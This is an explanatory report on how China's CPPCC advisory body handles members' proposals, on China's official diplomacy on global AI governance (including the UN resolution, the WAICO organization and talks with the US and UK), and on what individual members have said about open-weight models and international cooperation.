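# CPPCC members' proposals on global AI governance and China's international role

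## What is the CPPCC, and what counts as one of its proposals?

The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) is China's top political advisory body. Its National Committee has about 2,100 members, including senior Communist Party and state figures, leaders of the country's small non-Communist parties, scientists, and the founders of several large technology companies. Around the time of the committee's annual meeting in Beijing each March, many members submit written suggestions for government policy and discuss them with reporters. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now a regular subject. Much of what members say about it concerns Chinese industry, computing power and education, but some also discuss what rules governments might agree on for AI and what role China should play in writing them.

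Foreign readers mostly learn of these ideas from news stories about what Chinese "political advisers" or "delegates" want. Such a story may be based on a document that a ministry must answer, or only on a few remarks to a journalist. Readers need some knowledge of how the CPPCC works to tell which.

### An advisory body under Party leadership

The CPPCC is slightly older than the People's Republic. Its first session, in September 1949, acted in place of a legislature and declared the new state founded. It lost that role in 1954, when the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, first met. It kept the three functions set out in its *Charter of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024), an English text of the 2018 revision: consultation on major policy, "democratic oversight", and taking part in the discussion of state affairs. Under the charter, oversight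 means making comments, criticisms and suggestions, not blocking decisions.

The Party openly leads all of this. Members must uphold its leadership as a condition of membership. The CPC Central Committee's *中国共产党政治协商工作条例* (2022), the Party's regulation on political consultation, gives the central leadership alone the authority to set the main policy for such work. The CPPCC's chairman, Wang Huning, also belongs to the Standing Committee of the Political Bureau, the Party's innermost leadership group. The charter obliges CPPCC committees to "publicize and facilitate implementation of state foreign policy" and to promote people-to-people diplomacy, so a member who repeats the government's position on global AI rules to a foreign audience is doing part of the job.

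CPPCC members are nominated from 34 parties and "circles" (sectors of society), according to iChongqing's *CPPCC members submit proposals* (2022). They do not campaign for seats; the leadership of the outgoing National Committee reviews the candidates, and its Standing Committee decides the final list. The small parties, such as the Jiusan Society and the China Democratic League, accept the Communist Party's leadership and do not compete with it for power. Nancy Yu's *Two Sessions on AI*, a 2024 survey for the newsletter ChinaTalk, lists several members who spoke on AI that year: Zhou Hongyi, founder of the internet-security company Qihoo 360; Zhou Yuan, founder of the question-and-answer site Zhihu; Zhang Yunquan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computing institute; and a manager at the state broadcaster CCTV.

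The NPC meets in the same weeks as the CPPCC, and the Chinese press calls the two meetings the Two Sessions. The NPC is larger, with 2,878 deputies in March 2026 (China Information News, 2026) to the CPPCC's 2,125 members (People's Daily, 2026), and its votes have legal force. That month it approved the country's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 and passed three laws, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China's annual two sessions conclude* (2026). CPPCC members sat in on the NPC's session, discussed the same drafts and offered opinions. An NPC motion is legally binding once the NPC adopts it, but a CPPCC proposal has no legal force even if it is adopted, according to China Daily's *议案与提案 motion&proposal* (2010).

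In practice the two bodies differ less than the law suggests, since the NPC, in Yu's words, "pretty much obeys Party directives". But the distinction still matters when counting proposals. Press roundups, including Yu's, cover delegates to both bodies together, and a suggestion from an NPC deputy is not a CPPCC proposal, even if the two look similar in a news story.

Between the March sessions, the CPPCC works through a standing committee, ten special committees, and smaller meetings on single subjects. CGTN's *CPPCC handled 99.9% of 5,061 registered proposals in 2025* (2026) reports that the CPPCC held 98 consultative events in 2025. One regular event is the biweekly consultative meeting, where selected members discuss one policy subject with ministry officials.

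### From draft to reply

The CPPCC Guizhou Provincial Committee's *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024) defines a proposal (*ti'an* in Chinese) as a set of written opinions and suggestions that an eligible author puts to the full session or the standing committee and submits for examination. If the proposal passes, a designated body must handle it and reply in writing. These provincial rules are modelled on the national ones, which the National Committee's standing committee has since revised at a session that ended on August 26, 2025, covered in Xinhua's *CPPCC National Committee concludes standing committee session* (2025).

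A National Committee member who wants the government to fund AI training for engineers in poorer countries can file a proposal alone or with other members. Three kinds of group can also file proposals: a discussion group during the March session, a party or mass organization that belongs to the CPPCC, and a special committee. China Daily lists these four routes on the English pages it hosts for the CPPCC. These groups file only about one in ten proposals, but a party's central committee can file dozens at once. The Jiusan Society planned 63 for the 2024 session.

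A CPPCC member has to write her proposal before she travels to the session. In 2026, the session opened on March 4, and session proposals were due by 8 p.m. on March 5. The CPPCC examines later proposals separately during the year.

The proposals committee then examines the submissions, and few lose their status as proposals. Of the 5,865 that arrived by the deadline, the committee filed 5,005, merged 451 with others, and downgraded 409, or about 7 percent, to "opinions and suggestions", according to People's Daily's *关于政协十四届四次会议提案审查情况的报告* (2026). These three groups account for every submission, so none was rejected outright.

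| | March 2024 to March 2025 | March 2025 to March 2026 | March 2026 session alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 6,019 | 5,992 | 5,865 |
| Filed after examination | 5,091 | 5,061 | 5,005 |
| Filed by members | – | 4,578 | 4,502 |
| Filed by groups | – | 483 | 503 |
| Share answered | 99.9% | 99.9% | – |

The first column comes from a CGTN text that LINE Today carried, the other two from People's Daily.

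After the session, the proposals go to the bodies that will handle them. The CPPCC National Committee (2026) held its meeting on this work on March 30, 2026, and officials from the central offices of the Party and the government attended along with the handling bodies. State Council departments, the ministries and agencies under the premier, handled 4,868 CPPCC proposals in 2025, or 97.3 percent of the total, according to CGTN's *SCIO briefing on handling of NPC deputies' suggestions and CPPCC proposals in 2025* (2026). A subject that cuts across ministries can have one lead department and several assisting ones. The scientist's idea touches technology, aid and foreign policy, so it might well go to three departments, and the lead department will shape the answer.

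Every filed proposal must get a reply, even if the government has no intention of following it. Staff of the proposals committee also track the process, and in 2025 the committee picked 76 "key proposals" for closer supervision, according to the CPPCC National Committee's *2025 highlights* (2026). Separately, at the end of the year, some proposals are named "outstanding proposals". The CPPCC National Committee (2026) gave this label to 100 proposals from 2025, about 2 percent of those on file. It considered their quality and the recommendations of the bodies that handled them, so the label partly reflects which advice the ministries found useful.

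### What "accepted" means

English-language reports of the yearly figures are easy to misread. Xinhua's *China's top political advisory body starts annual session* (2026) reports 5,061 proposals "accepted for processing" and a response rate of 99.9 percent. CGTN used "registered" and "handling rate" for the same numbers. "Accepted" translates the Chinese term *li'an*, to put on file, which means that the proposal passed examination and an office must now reply to it. It does not mean that the government agreed with the proposal, and the response rate counts refusals as well as agreements.

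Official adoption figures are hard to interpret. At the 2026 briefing on the previous year's work, officials said that State Council departments had adopted more than 4,900 suggestions and introduced over 2,200 related policy measures. These figures combine the work of NPC deputies and CPPCC members, who together sent the departments 13,622 submissions. One submission can contain several suggestions, so dividing adopted suggestions by submissions does not give a success rate. Results also vary with what is counted. For 2016, the State Council Information Office (2017) put the share of issues "resolved or planned for gradual resolution" at 81.9 percent, a generous measure of success because it includes issues that had not yet been resolved. The departments reported adopting about 3,000 suggestions that year, out of more than 11,700 submissions.

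None of these totals gives a separate figure for AI or AI diplomacy. The committee sorts proposals under five headings (economic, political, cultural, social and ecological), with no separate heading for foreign policy. The yearly report to the March 2026 session mentions AI as a policy subject once, in a sentence about emerging industries.

### Four kinds of evidence

Statements by CPPCC members on AI reach the public in four forms, and they differ a good deal in what they can prove.

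A filed proposal is the strongest evidence of what a member formally asked the state to do. If its date and text are available, it also shows whether the member raised an idea before or after the government did. Filing does not mean that the CPPCC as a whole endorses the proposal. In practice, it is hard to confirm that a proposal was filed. The Shanghai Information Office's *Shanghai's CPPCC members take proposals to Beijing* (2025) is typical of pre-session coverage. It reported that 107 Shanghai members were leaving for the capital "bringing proposals", and that one of them, Lu Hongbin, wanted local rules for generative AI ahead of a national law. The story is good evidence of Lu's view, but it appeared the day before the session opened, so it could not show that the proposals committee had filed anything. It also leaves unclear which of the ideas it describes, if any, were in a written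 proposal.

Press interviews and remarks show what a member was willing to say in public on a given day. They are plentiful and often franker than official documents. However, ministries do not have to answer them, and members who run companies have products to sell. Yu noted that Zhou Hongyi, who runs an internet security business, wanted the government to work with firms that have "AI + security" capabilities, and added that this advice was perhaps self-serving. The charter forbids members to use their seats for private gain, but expertise and self-interest are hard to separate for someone in Zhou's position.

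Signed articles are the best source for a member's reasoning because they give the argument at length and in the member's own name. But a professor or former diplomat who sits on the CPPCC usually holds other posts, and may be writing in one of those capacities. Membership is some indication of the author's standing, but it does not make the article an act of the CPPCC.

Official summaries of consultative meetings are the most authoritative in tone and the least specific. The CPPCC National Committee's *CPPCC members discuss advancing 'AI Plus' initiative* (2026) covers a biweekly meeting on July 31, 2026, about the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy. Wang Huning presided and opened with the Party's decisions on the subject. Twelve members spoke, and officials from the state planning commission and the ministries for science and for industry gave briefings. In a single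 sentence near the end, "the participants" call for wider international cooperation on AI and a fair system of global governance. This shows that the subject came up and that the CPPCC was willing to publish the view as a shared one. The summary leaves out who raised it, in what words, and whether anyone disagreed. It also lists no one from the Foreign Ministry among those giving briefings, which suggests that diplomacy was a side issue.

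### What the public can read

Some of the content of CPPCC proposals is now public, so Yu's 2024 statement that the texts were unavailable and that outsiders had to rely on Chinese media coverage is too strong as a general rule, though it was broadly fair for the full texts. According to the yearly report to the March 2026 session, more than 2,000 excerpts from proposals were published over the preceding year, along with some 80 "proposal stories" about cases where a proposal had an effect. The CPPCC has also published a book of selected proposals from the current term with the official responses. Much less is available in English. The pages that China Daily hosts include a list of past proposals, each with a title and about one line of summary.

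In 2014 the State Council's General Office told departments to publish their replies to proposals on matters of wide public concern, in summary from 2015 and in full from 2017, according to Xinhua's *Authority demands transparency in handling lawmakers' suggestions* (2014). Departments have considerable discretion in deciding which matters are of wide public concern. A published reply on AI is more valuable than interviews because it shows what a ministry was willing to say officially.

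So the record is partial, and the CPPCC selects it for its own reasons. Two thousand excerpts would cover at most about two-fifths of a year's filed proposals, and "proposal stories" are by design about successes. The same problem affects scholarship. In *以协商实现治理*, Chen Zhouwang and Zhao Wenjie (2021) studied proposals from 2012 to 2020 that the Shanghai CPPCC had chosen to publish on its website, and found that their quality varied by policy subject. This selection reveals little about the proposals left off the site.

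Members also send in short reports on "social conditions and public opinion", which far outnumber proposals and which the CPPCC can edit and pass upward. It had received more than 60,000 of them in 2026 by the end of August, according to Legal Daily's *全国政协坚持调查研究和协商议政相贯通* (2026), an account of a government press conference on the CPPCC's work. In 2025 the proposals committee sent on 450 such reports as part of an effort to reuse good proposals in that form. A member could express a view on China's AI diplomacy in one of these reports and never mention it to a journalist, so the lack of a published proposal on some point is weak evidence that no member has raised it.

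## What is China's official position on global AI governance?

The Chinese government has published far more about its AI diplomacy than the CPPCC has about members' proposals. Since October 2023 it has issued a statement of principles, sponsored a UN resolution, founded an international organization, and held talks on AI with the United States and Britain. All of these steps are dated and most have a text, so readers can check whether an idea was already policy when a CPPCC member raised it.

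| Date | Step | Form |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese statement of principles |
| May 2024 | First US-China AI talks | Intergovernmental dialogue |
| July 1, 2024 | General Assembly resolution 78/311 | Non-binding UN resolution |
| September 25, 2024 | AI capacity-building plan | Chinese plan |
| May 20, 2025 | First UK-China AI talks | Intergovernmental dialogue |
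| July 26, 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Conference document |
| July 26, 2025 | Proposal for a world AI organization | Speech by Premier Li Qiang |
| September 23, 2025 | AI+ International Cooperation Initiative | Chinese appeal to other states |
| July 16, 2026 | Agreement founding the organization | Treaty |

### The 2023 principles

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which President Xi Jinping put forward, has eleven points, and later Chinese documents reuse much of its vocabulary.

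China's point on sovereignty is mainly that anyone who offers AI products or services to another country should respect its sovereignty, follow its laws and accept its legal jurisdiction. China also opposes using a lead in AI to manipulate opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's "social system". Governments could endorse that position to prevent foreign meddling in their elections or to stop foreign chatbots from discussing their leaders.

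Under the initiative, every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. China encourages the sharing of open-source technology and opposes exclusive blocs, technology monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that cut AI supply chains. The text does not mention the United States. But Washington had introduced export controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and updated them in the same month the initiative appeared, according to the chronology in Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang's *分化的南方* (2026), a Fudan University report on AI governance in the Global South.

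On safety, the initiative calls for testing and assessment by level of risk, systems that people can audit and trace, and AI that always remains under human control. It also calls on states, "especially major powers", to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. It sets no risk thresholds and assigns no one to check compliance.

China also supports "discussing", within the UN framework, the establishment of an international body to coordinate major questions of AI development, security and governance. This commits China only to discussions, and leaves open what powers the body would have and whether China would accept its decisions.

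### The UN as "main channel"

Foreign Minister Wang Yi expressed China's preference for the UN more strongly in September 2024. At a meeting on AI capacity building, he said the world had only one system and one set of rules, with the UN at its core, and called for an AI governance mechanism within the UN that included all countries. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026), a study of Chinese diplomats' statements, quotes the speech.

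The July 2025 Action Plan turned this preference into a programme, with the UN as the "main channel" for cooperation. According to Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the World AI Conference in Shanghai and its accompanying high-level governance meeting issued the plan, which describes AI as a potential "international public good". China hosts the conference and the plan reflects its policy, but as a conference document it does not bind China or the governments that sent delegates. In June 2026, a government white paper on reforming global governance, which Cai and Guan cite, again presented the 2023 initiative as a key part of China's approach.

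In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that these initiatives cannot produce binding regulation and points out that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. For now, then, a government that wants AI rules made through the UN is in practice choosing non-binding ones.

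The UN General Assembly suits China's interests as well as its principles, because each state has one vote and developing countries are well represented. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło therefore ask how much Beijing's multilateralism reflects a belief in inclusive governance and how much it reflects a preference for a favorable venue, though it could easily reflect both.

### Capacity building

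China's policy has been most active in capacity building, which means helping poorer countries get the training, computing, data and skills they need to develop, use and govern AI. On July 1, 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus resolution 78/311, a nonbinding Chinese proposal on international cooperation in AI capacity building. The resolution encourages practical help for developing countries and supports giving them a larger voice in AI governance. It also calls for an "open, fair, and non-discriminatory business environment", language that fits China's complaints about technology restrictions.

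China followed it with a capacity-building plan in September 2024. It also set up a "Group of Friends" at the UN with Zambia. The group's second meeting, in May 2025, drew representatives of more than 70 countries and international organizations, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. The same month, the Foreign Ministry hosted a workshop at Tsinghua University for 37 people from 35 developing countries. The newsletter describes such workshops as an important part of the policy but calls details of how China would carry out the rest "sparse".

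In June 2025, for example, the Chinese government and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on those weapons, ran their first AI capacity-building course in Shanghai. China's delegation to the OPCW told the organization's executive council later that year that the course had 39 trainees from 28 countries. It was a small programme, with an average of fewer than two trainees per country. They studied uses of AI in chemistry and exchanged experience of developing and governing it. The OPCW's secretariat then published a report on the results with recommendations for its own work on AI.

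At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi made a larger commitment, promising developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Meeting that pledge would take about 26 courses the size of the OPCW course every year.

The Foreign Ministry's *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025) is broader and looser. China presented it on September 23, 2025, at a meeting on development. It extends China's domestic "AI Plus" approach to other countries through five "campaigns", which cover public well-being, science and technology, industry, culture, and talent training. In the first, for instance, countries would use AI for drug research and telemedicine and to extend medical services to remote regions. Governments are to carry out the campaigns "in light of their national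 conditions". The text contains no budget, deadline or measure of progress, so a country could claim to follow it without doing anything new.

### A new organization in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the most concrete product of the policy. Li Qiang proposed it on July 26, 2025, in a speech to the World AI Conference. *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, cites unnamed sources who described WAICO as a platform for practical cooperation and for helping the Global South. They expected it to bring countries' rules and technical standards closer together and gradually form a global governance framework. Shanghai was then the tentative choice for the headquarters.

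Less than a year later, on July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement there, with Wang Yi signing for China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Xi announced its establishment the next day and called it China's answer to "the call of the Global South".

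According to Magliveras's article-by-article review of the agreement, WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions are to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, support capacity building, coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards, promote joint research and open-source work, and cooperate with the UN and other international bodies. Its powers are modest. A council of all member states decides by consensus where possible and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting, and a secretariat handles administration. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union. Other governments, companies and individuals may also give money if the council approves and the gift does not distort the organization's purposes.

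Any state may apply to join. Eight more signed on July 30 and 31, 2026, as CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records; CGAIG is Fudan's centre for global AI governance. That brought the total to 37. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists them by region:

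| Region | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | 16 | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | 13 | Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, South Africa |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

The list does not include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea or any member of the European Union. The absence of India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates matters more, because the organization claims to serve the Global South. Cai and Guan name those three and Brazil as the leading examples of developing countries with enough capital, market size or diplomatic weight to try to shape AI rules themselves. Of the four, only Brazil has signed.

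China is still recruiting members. At a meeting of Mekong countries in November 2026, Wang Yi invited more of them to join, the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson said on November 5. Thailand, whose foreign minister co-chaired the meeting, was the only Mekong country not on SESEC's list.

WAICO was not yet operating in early November 2026. Its agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved ratification on November 6, in a decision republished by Beijing Daily. China was the first founding member to take that step, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). At a press conference on November 9, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China would keep working towards its "physical operation". The low threshold should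 let WAICO start soon, but Magliveras warns that it could also start with very few members. If it had three, two would make a quorum.

How WAICO fits with the "main channel" is less clear than Chinese statements suggest. In 2023 China backed discussion of an institution within the UN framework. But WAICO has its own treaty, members and budget, and China Economic Review, drawing on the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. The formal link is a provision in WAICO's agreement that it promote "convergence" with the UN's work. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. His presence helps China argue that WAICO is compatible with the UN's role.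 But if WAICO members agree on standards in Shanghai and then bring them to the UN as a group, WAICO will be influencing the UN. Magliveras thinks UN negotiators could hardly ignore such work if it included binding rules.

Xinhua's description of WAICO as the "first" is also open to question, because the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence is older. That partnership works with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and SESEC treats it as WAICO's counterpart.

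### Talks with Washington and London

China also discusses AI with individual governments. It held its first official AI dialogue with the United States in May 2024, under President Biden, but no second followed for two years. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, the Foreign Ministry confirmed, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement said that the two "leading AI powers" should work together on development and governance, but gave no agenda.

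Xiao Qian (2026) observed in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Beijing had still not publicly set out specific objectives at the end of August, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, suggested starting with criminal and terrorist misuse of AI and with emergency contact points between agencies. Nothing in the official announcement indicates that the government had adopted these ideas.

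Reports differ on how much Trump and Xi's September 2026 summit achieved on AI. CBS News (2026) headlined its report *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes only an agreement to continue a dialogue and to discuss a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents, and quotes the US trade representative as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". On either account, the summit produced no binding agreement on AI.

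The disagreement was plainer at the November meeting in Shenzhen, where Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two had nonetheless agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would fit the 2023 initiative's call for human control and military restraint, but an official's television interview is weaker evidence of a commitment than a joint text.

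The dialogue with Britain, first held in Beijing on May 20, 2025, has a thinner public record. The head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department led the Chinese side, which included officials from the planning, science, industry and internet authorities. A Foreign Office director led the British side. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the Chinese summary mentions support for "healthy, safe, and orderly development", the UN's Global Digital Compact and help for developing countries. Britain had published no summary when the newsletter appeared. *AI Safety in China* suggested that the two sides might have discussed the dangers of the most advanced models, given Britain's interest in the subject, but could not confirm it.

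### Vague by design?

Critics say that little of this diplomacy binds China. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło make this argument in the most detail. They collected 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025, sorted passages by theme, and counted which themes appeared together with AI. Of 412 such pairings, 40 percent were with development, 29 percent with governance and 13 percent with security. Surveillance and China's own use of algorithms for control did not appear, and the diplomats said little about how anyone would enforce the principles they promoted. The researchers conclude that China uses "normative ambiguity" deliberately, since words like "fairness" and "inclusiveness" can unite a large coalition without committing China to legal standards.

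The counts are good evidence of what Chinese diplomats emphasize, but weaker evidence of intent. UN speeches are usually vague, and without a similar count for American or European diplomats it is hard to tell how unusual China's are. The study also predates the WAICO agreement, which does create legal obligations. From Magliveras's account, these concern running and paying for the organization, so a member could meet them all without changing how it builds or uses AI.

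A related worry is that China's standards may become WAICO members' standards without a vote if China supplies the training, the models and much of the expertise. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and notes that most members have limited technical capabilities. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before Washington launched Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI supply chains. The dates therefore do not support reading the original proposal as a reply to Pax Silica, though some people in US policy circles have read WAICO that way, according to Xiao.

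China replies that the alternative is worse, and its delegation to the OPCW argued that a few states must not monopolize AI and its governance and turn them into a "rich countries' club". An opinion article published by the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) responded to a US State Department warning about exporting "techno-authoritarian governance" by arguing that WAICO, unlike some Western-led processes, imposes no ideological conditions on members. The agreement's membership rules confirm this openness. The article also praised voting rights for companies, but these do not appear in Magliveras's account of the signed text, in which member states take the decisions. Open membership also does not answer the complaint about enforcement, because an organization that imposes few obligations can easily admit everyone.

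Governments in the Global South have their own reasons to join WAICO. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference and said that WAICO could become a leading institution. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), which groups post-Soviet states, welcomed WAICO in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as a step towards "balanced rules" that also serve countries still building their digital capacity. The need behind this praise is genuine, even though praise is expected at a founding. Cai and Guan count 260 data centres in all of Africa, compared with 4,438 in the United States, and many poorer governments put crop warnings and public health ahead of the catastrophic risks of frontier models.

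A country can join WAICO without taking China's side. Cai and Guan find that developing countries commonly combine a data protection law modelled on the EU's with American cloud services, Chinese-backed infrastructure and ethical principles from UNESCO. They see the appeal of China's affordable infrastructure and open models, but also a risk of dependence that each country has to judge case by case. They advise governments to include clauses in foreign technology contracts, including those with Chinese suppliers, that prevent lock-in to one supplier.

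## What have CPPCC members said and proposed about AI beyond China?

CPPCC members' most relevant statements on AI beyond China are few, and none is a proposal known to be on file.

| Date | Who | Form | What they argued or asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Zhu Songchun | Group interview | Train talent so that China wins the race for general AI |
| March 2024 | Zhang Yunquan | Press remarks | Pool state resources to build "sovereign" models |
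| March 2025 | Li Jinghong | Planned proposal | An AI law with international cooperation as one of six subjects |
| March 7, 2026 | Wang Jian | Interview | Judge countries by what their AI contributes to the world |
| March 11, 2026 | Miao Wei | Signed article | Cooperate across borders on problems such as cybercrime |
| July 31, 2026 | Participants in a biweekly meeting | Official summary | Expand cooperation and use multilateral platforms |
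| September 17, 2026 | Zhang Yunquan | Newspaper dialogue | Share AI's benefits with all of humanity |

### The July 2026 meeting

Twelve members spoke at the July 31 meeting on "AI Plus". According to the CPPCC National Committee, the participants wanted more international cooperation on AI and wanted to use "multilateral platforms" to promote a fair and equitable system of global governance.

That sentence does not specify the platforms, which could be the UN, the BRICS group of emerging economies, or WAICO, then two weeks old. The choice matters because China has to negotiate with the United States and the European Union at the UN but not in WAICO. Xi Jinping had already called for a governance system in much the same terms on July 17, the state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reported.

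Wang Huning, the CPPCC's chairman, had asked members to focus on independent innovation, using AI across industries, and preventing risks. He also wanted suggestions on regulation and on an "open innovation ecosystem". His published list did not include international governance, so either a speaker raised it or the officials who drafted the summary added it.

### Wang Jian's case for open weights

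Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs the research institute Zhejiang Lab, has made the most developed argument. In an interview during the March 2026 session, published as China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry* (2026), he said that what matters is "which country can make a greater contribution to the world through AI", rather than the race between China and the United States that many people worry about. He thought China could contribute the most because its companies share their models.

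Wang pointed out that what people call "open source" AI is usually open weights, meaning that a company publishes a model's trained parameters so that others can run and adapt it. He said that open weights share the computing power and electricity that went into training, which may have cost huge sums, while open code mainly shares a programmer's intellectual effort. He concluded that publishing a large model means more than publishing a program. He expected China's progress to help the Global South, but did not ask the government for any specific action.

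The argument is right about training. A company trains a model once, at great expense, and anyone can then copy it for almost nothing. A university in Nairobi can download the weights without paying for the training again. It can keep patient records on its own machines and adapt the model to Swahili, and the developer cannot switch off the university's copy. The university would have much less control if it subscribed to a model running on a foreign company's servers.

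But the cost of developing a model is a bad measure of its value to someone else. A poor country was never going to spend a fortune training a frontier model, so getting one free does not save it that money. The benefit depends on whether the country can use the model, which requires several things that do not come with the weights.

The most obvious barrier is hardware. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes of memory just to load, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Compressing each parameter to half a byte cuts this to 35 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Many of the strongest open models are several times larger. Some use a "mixture of experts" design, which saves computation by activating only part of the model for each word, but the whole model normally still has to be in memory. In their report on the Global South, Cai and Guan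 treat computing power and chips as the threshold for entry into AI.

Whoever runs the model must also keep paying for electricity, because each answer uses power on top of the training power that Wang counted. Zhang Yunquan, the computing researcher and CPPCC member, gave a sense of the national scale in September 2026, when he said that China's daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) in March. Miao Wei, another member, wrote that AI needs a great deal of electricity and that some countries and regions already have too little.

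Countries also need data and people who can install a model, secure it, test it and correct its mistakes. If an open-weight model gives bad medical advice in Hausa, a Nigerian team can retrain it, but only if the team has engineers, computing time and good medical text in Hausa. In a Zhejiang University report on the global "intelligence gap", *全球智能鸿沟的演变态势与普惠路径研究*, Fang Xingdong and colleagues (2026) list unrepresentative data and uneven skills alongside the unequal distribution of computing power. The UN Secretary-General (2025) warned in a report on financing AI capacity building that, without targeted help, many countries could become mere consumers of AI designed elsewhere, or suppliers of resources for it.

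Anyone can read a program's source code and rebuild the program from it. A model's open weights are a very long list of numbers, and nobody can reproduce the model from scratch without the training data and methods. So Wang is right that more resources go into weights than into code, but recipients learn less from weights about how to build the next model.

This suggests that open weights help most in countries that already have some data centres and engineers, such as Brazil or Indonesia. Poorer countries can use smaller models or rent computing, though renting brings back some of the dependence that open weights were supposed to remove. For them, Wang's argument is much stronger if China also offers training and affordable computing. To support his larger claim that China can contribute the most, Wang would need to compare who uses each country's AI and what they gain from it, which he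 did not do.

Wang also kept some element of competition. He said that with open-weight models, "we are defining how this new stage of development should proceed", and a country that defines how everyone else develops AI is leading, even if it gives its models away.

### Miao Wei on cybercrime and competition

Miao Wei sits on the CPPCC's Standing Committee and is a former minister of industry and information technology. On March 11, 2026, he published a long signed article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. He pointed to AI's "cross-border characteristics" and called for international cooperation on issues such as cybercrime, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the newsletter AI Safety in China's survey of AI at that year's Two Sessions.

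This request is narrower than Wang's and probably easier to act on. A gang in one country can use AI to imitate the voice of a victim's daughter in another and move the stolen money through a third. Police in any one country will struggle to investigate alone, and the three governments can exchange evidence without agreeing on who should lead the world in AI. Miao's domestic suggestions were more concrete. He wanted "sandboxes", in which companies try out AI products under a regulator's supervision, and an emergency system linking several departments, with regular drills.

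Most of the article was about China's own strength. *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026), from Tracking People's Daily, translates much of it. In the translation, Miao calls AI development a competition among both enterprises and countries. The original Chinese is a little stronger and puts more weight on the competition between countries.

He also described open models quite differently from Wang. Miao credited open source with helping China catch up and pull ahead. He said it drew on talent at home and abroad, lowered costs for small companies and sped up the use of AI in industry. He argued that American companies had limited the spread of the technology by keeping their models closed. His examples of Chinese companies with open models included Alibaba, where Wang built the cloud business.

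The two accounts are compatible, since a free model can help a clinic in Laos while winning users and influence for the company that made it. Wang's emphasis on contribution would look much more convincing if Chinese companies took a clear lead and still published their best models, because they would then have more to lose by giving them away.

### Racing, catching up and sharing

Two years earlier, members' remarks were more clearly about competition. At a CPPCC session group interview on March 10, 2024, Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, called general AI a "crucial technological race" and said the key to winning was to nurture talent, according to Global Times' *China to chart AI exploration path aligned with national reality* (2024). By general AI, he meant systems that can perform an unlimited range of everyday tasks and find tasks for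 themselves. He also hoped China's path would benefit all of humanity, but the article did not explain how other countries would share in the result.

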